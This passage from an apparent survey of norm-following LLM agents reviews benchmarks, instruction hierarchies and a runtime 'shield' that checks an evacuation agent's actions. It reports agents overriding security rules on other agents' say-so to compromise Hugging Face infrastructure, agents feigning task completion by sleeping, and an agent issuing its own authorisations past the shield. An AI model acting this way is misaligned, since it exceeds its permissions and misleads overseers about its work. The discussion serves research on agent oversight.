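The rules in these tests were written down somewhere, but *NormGym* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents can work out a norm that nobody tells them. The agent is a newcomer in a simulated café, library or other public place, where all the other agents follow scripts. It has a simple task, such as ordering at the counter and then leaving. A hidden norm applies to everyone. When an agent breaks it, a red cross marks that agent for one step. The newcomer loses 20 points each time it breaks the norm, twice what it earns for reaching a goal.

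The 50 norms are deliberately arbitrary, so that a model cannot simply recall them from its training. They belong to four families:

- **Access** (12 norms) concerns where agents may go. For example, everyone must leave by the left door.
- **Procedure** (11 norms) concerns how or when an agent may act. For example, nobody may move on turns divisible by three.
- **Coordination** (16 norms) concerns the shape of the queue at the counter, such as a zigzag.
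- **Allocation** (11 norms) concerns who may use what. For example, agents in orange leave by the left door, those in green by the bottom door and those in blue by the right door.

The newcomer first spends 200 steps in the café. At each step, the model gives its reasoning, an action, its current belief about the norm in ordinary language, and its confidence in that belief as a number from 0 to 1. It then carries its last belief unchanged into six test episodes, three in the café and three in an unfamiliar place. Li and colleagues designed these episodes so that taking the shortest route would break the norm. An episode counts as a success only if the agent reaches both goals without a violation.

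| Agent | Success in the café | Success in a new place | Goals reached in the café |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 55.3% | 51.3% | 95.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 44.0% | 40.7% | 86.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.0% | 16.7% | 90.3% |
| Ministral-3-8B | 3.3% | 4.0% | 49.7% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 1.3% | 0.6% | 38.3% |
| GLM-4.6V-Flash | 0% | 0% | 11.7% |
| Llama-3.2-11B | 0% | 0% | 3.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, told the norm | 90.7% | 88.7% | 99.7% |

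Human volunteers tried 25 of the norms, with a success rate of 88 per cent when only the best performance on each is counted. This shows that the tasks are solvable, but not how well an average person would do.

The last row separates knowing a norm from following it. GPT-5.6 Sol's success rate in the café more than doubled when it was given the true norm in words, so its main difficulty was finding out the norm. Even then, it failed in about 9 per cent of episodes. Almost all of these failures were violations, since it reached nearly all its goals. The failure rate was about 15 per cent for norms about procedure and allocation.

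Li and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Sol score how closely each belief matched the true norm on a scale from 1 to 7. A score of 7 means the same rule in other words, 5 means the right kind of behaviour but the wrong specific rule, and 1 means an unrelated rule. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 70,000 beliefs, including its own. Thirty people then reviewed a sample and agreed with about 70 per cent of the scores. They saw each score and the model's explanation before answering, so their agreement is weaker support for the scores than independent scoring would have been.

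A belief can score 6 even if it adds a false rule to the right one. A second analysis therefore split each final belief into separate rules and sorted them into five groups: correct, partially correct, restating the task, unsupported, and contradicting the true norm. Claude Opus 5 often stated four or more rules. Of its rules, 43 per cent were unsupported and 29 per cent restated the task. GPT-5.6 Sol stated fewer rules, and 34 per cent of them were at least partially correct, but unsupported and contradictory rules were also common.

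These percentages make the beliefs look worse than they are. Each community has only one norm, so if an agent states it perfectly and adds three other rules, only a quarter of its rules are correct. In one case, Claude Opus 5 correctly described a queue that bends to the left, but also believed that agents had to leave by a fixed route and keep out of several areas. Additions like these may only send an agent on a detour, but for U, an invented ban on climbing near BRAVO could conflict with a real clearance.

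The format of the beliefs makes such additions hard to remove. Each belief has one confidence number, so the agent cannot record high confidence about the queue and low confidence about the exit. In Jason, each rule could be a separate entry with a label for its evidence.

The models also made poor use of evidence against their beliefs. GPT-5.6 Sol believed for 56 steps that agents must stay more than six squares away from members of other groups. During that time, other agents broke this supposed rule 173 times without a penalty. The model revised the belief only after it received a penalty itself. Most human volunteers reported learning either from others' behaviour or equally from that and their own mistakes. Training a small model on some norms raised its success on unfamiliar ones from 0 to at most 13.7 per cent, but it still learned almost nothing from watching others.

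### Duties that come due later

An agent can have the right duty in its context and still fail to act on it when the time comes. In psychology, prospective memory is the ability to carry out an intention later. *Prospective Memory for Proactive LLM Agents* (2026) applies the idea to agents that must decide which stored intention to act on now.

*PM-Bench* (Liu and Gabriel, 2026) tests this ability over a simulated week. The agent goes through 80 everyday scenes and has to fit in tasks such as taking medicine at 21:00 or booking an appointment when a slot opens. Some tasks come up again only days later, and others change or are cancelled. Both missed and unnecessary actions lower the score. An agent that does 60 tasks on time, misses 20 and takes 20 unnecessary actions scores 2 × 60 / (2 × 60 + 20 + 20), or 75 per cent.

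Eight models averaged 60.0 per cent without any help. Their average was highest, at 65.1 per cent, when they could switch on regular reminders to check for changes. GPT-5.4 scored highest with those reminders, at 79.1 per cent. In every setup, the models completed no more than half of the tasks carried over from an earlier day and no more than half of the tasks whose details had changed. The week had only seven carried-over tasks, so the result for those is rough.

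In one setup, which resembles a belief base for duties, the agent keeps a written list of its pending tasks, their times or cues, and whether it has done them. The list raised the average score only to 62.8 per cent, and performance on carried-over tasks fell from 44.6 to 37.5 per cent. Automatic reminders every 30 minutes helped agents catch changes but more than doubled the number of unnecessary actions. Unlike an agent with Jason plans such as U's, an LLM agent with a list has to remember to compare the time with every deadline while doing other work.

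Deadlines are especially hard because a model "observes tokens, not elapsed time" (*Can LLMs Perceive Time?*, 2026). In *AgentTime*, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko (2026) asked agents that could check a clock to work on tasks for a set time, from about a minute to 60 hours. GPT-6 Astra finished within 5 per cent of the requested time in 63 per cent of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 39 per cent and Claude Fable 5.1 in 4 per cent. On the longest request for each task, Fable 5.1 stopped early in 89 per cent of runs, typically after about a third of the requested time.

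The request to keep working is a maintenance duty, so an agent does not fulfil it merely by stopping on time. In 14 of the 158 GPT-6 Astra runs that Ofengenden and Andriushchenko reviewed, the agent appeared to finish and then explicitly slept, which a check of the stopping time alone would not have caught.

*Real-Time Deadlines Reveal Fragile Temporal Adaptation in LLM Strategic Dialogues* (2026) reports that agents negotiating against a clock often did much better when the program gave them the remaining time. As a partial remedy, U's program could likewise add "20 seconds left to report ALPHA" to the context at *t* = 340. But the program would then need its own record of the duty and its deadline, so part of the belief base would again be outside the model.

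### Ranking sources and marking data

Developers usually restore some structure by ranking the sources of instructions. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes a "chain of command" that gives every instruction a level of authority. Anthropic similarly distinguishes three parties that its Claude models serve: Anthropic, operators who build products on Claude, and end users. Researchers call such a ranking an instruction hierarchy. *IH-Benchmark* (2026) explains that it concerns which instruction prevails in a conflict, not whether a model can follow a given instruction.

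Models apply these rankings unevenly. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) tested eight models on formatting and style instructions in the system message that conflicted with the user's. Some models favoured the system message, some favoured the user, and for others the instruction's position made no difference. More ranks make the problem harder. *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents* (2026) reports accuracy of 42.7 per cent for the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, and 39.4 per cent for GPT-5.4. OpenAI had reported over 99 per cent for GPT-5 on tests with two ranks.

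A ranking helps U decide between a controller's instruction and another pilot's suggestion, but it does not separate facts from norms, because controllers pass on both.

Another approach separates instructions from data. OpenAI's first Model Spec, which thezvi quotes in *On OpenAI's Model Spec*, required models to treat instructions inside quotations, files and tool outputs as information. *ASIDE* (2025) builds the separation into the model by rotating the vector that represents each data token, so the same word has a different vector in an instruction than in a document.

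Training can also teach the difference. In *Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts*, Chen, Kariyappa and colleagues (2026) trained two small models on pairs of instructions that each ask the model to process the other. The correct response applies the higher-ranking instruction to the text of the lower-ranking one. On other kinds of conflict, the trained models kept more of their normal performance, with gains of 34.3 and 19.4 percentage points. To show why such training is needed, the researchers cite an incident in which OpenAI agents compromised parts of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Some of the agents had taken messages from other agents as authorisation to override their security rules.

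The distinction between instructions and data resembles the one between adopting a norm and merely believing that it exists. It differs from the distinction between norms and facts because a norm can arrive as data. If U looks up the southern airspace's reporting rule, for example, it should believe that the rule exists but not follow it in the north.

The controller's instruction is a harder case because a transcript of a radio call is also data. U should act on the instruction only because the developer has instructed U to follow valid clearances. The developer's instruction is a conditional norm, the transcript provides the fact that meets its condition, and U derives its duty by detachment.

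### A checker outside the model

Kekatos, Nikou and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents*, don't rely on the model to keep track of its duties. Their simulated agent organises medical evacuations. It reads requests, chooses landing zones, asks for clearances and manages casualty records. Its duties include these:

- It may make a casualty's record available to a partner only if someone has recently authorised this for that casualty and that partner.
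- It may launch an aircraft only with a recent clearance and launch authority.
- If a casualty is urgent, it must launch within an hour of the report.

A separate program, the shield, stands between the agent and its tools and handles each proposed action in four steps:

1. It turns the action into a typed event that records the time, the actor, the tool and the details.
2. It applies the event to a copy of its model of the world, which includes the locations of records and a log of authorisations.
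3. It checks the result against the duties, most of which are logical formulas.
4. If the check succeeds, it carries out the action. Otherwise it discards the copy and tells the agent which kind of duty was the obstacle.

This restores the types and source labels that U's text had lost. The facts are in the world model and the norms are in a separate set of rules, so it doesn't matter if the agent's own notes are muddled. Each authorisation names a casualty, so permission to share one person's record cannot count as permission to share another's, much as a report of one passing of ALPHA should not count for the next.

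The shield checks the one-hour deadline backwards. In simplified form, the rule is

launch(*m*) ∧ urgent(*m*) → the casualty report for *m* arrived within the past hour

If the report arrived at 10:00, a launch at 10:50 passes but one at 11:05 fails. Because the rule depends only on past events, later events cannot change the verdict. Kekatos and colleagues tried a second checking program that could not measure time. It found five of the six violations of time-related duties in their test cases and missed only the late launch.

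Checking only past events has two drawbacks. If the agent never launches, the shield finds no violation because it has no launch to check. If the agent is not ready until 11:05, the shield refuses the launch, and an urgent casualty waits even longer. A designer would do better to record the breach and let a person decide. Kekatos and colleagues acknowledge that their rules cannot express a duty still to be fulfilled, such as getting a casualty to a surgical facility.

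The same limits would apply to U. A shield could refuse a command to descend from 5,000 feet, but it could not stop a gust from changing U's altitude. It also could not prevent a missing report on ALPHA by refusing an action, because the violation is an omission. To detect that violation at *t* = 361, it would need events from a clock, as U's Jason plans did.

Kekatos and colleagues tested the shield in 400 simulated missions with a simple scripted planner that did not include the rules about sharing records. The shield reduced the share of missions that violated a duty from 77 per cent to zero. The share that delivered the casualty's record also fell, from 100 to 85 per cent, because in some missions no permitted facility was within reach.

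They also replaced the script with a small language model, Llama 3.2 3B. In ordinary missions, it reached a prohibited state once in 12 runs without the shield and never in 12 runs with it, which is too few runs to show a difference. The shield refused an average of 4.6 actions per mission.

An audit then found two weaknesses in the shield, which have since been corrected. Some tools could produce a restricted effect without passing through the relevant check, so correct rules did not guarantee compliance. The agent could also issue authorisations it was supposed to get from someone else. The shield now records who issued each authorisation and ignores any issued by the agent.

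Even this system has to interpret ordinary language. An aircraft with protective medical markings must not carry military supplies, but its manifest might list only "cargo" in the official field and mention ammunition in the free text. The shield searches that text for words on a fixed list, so it can miss military supplies described in other words.
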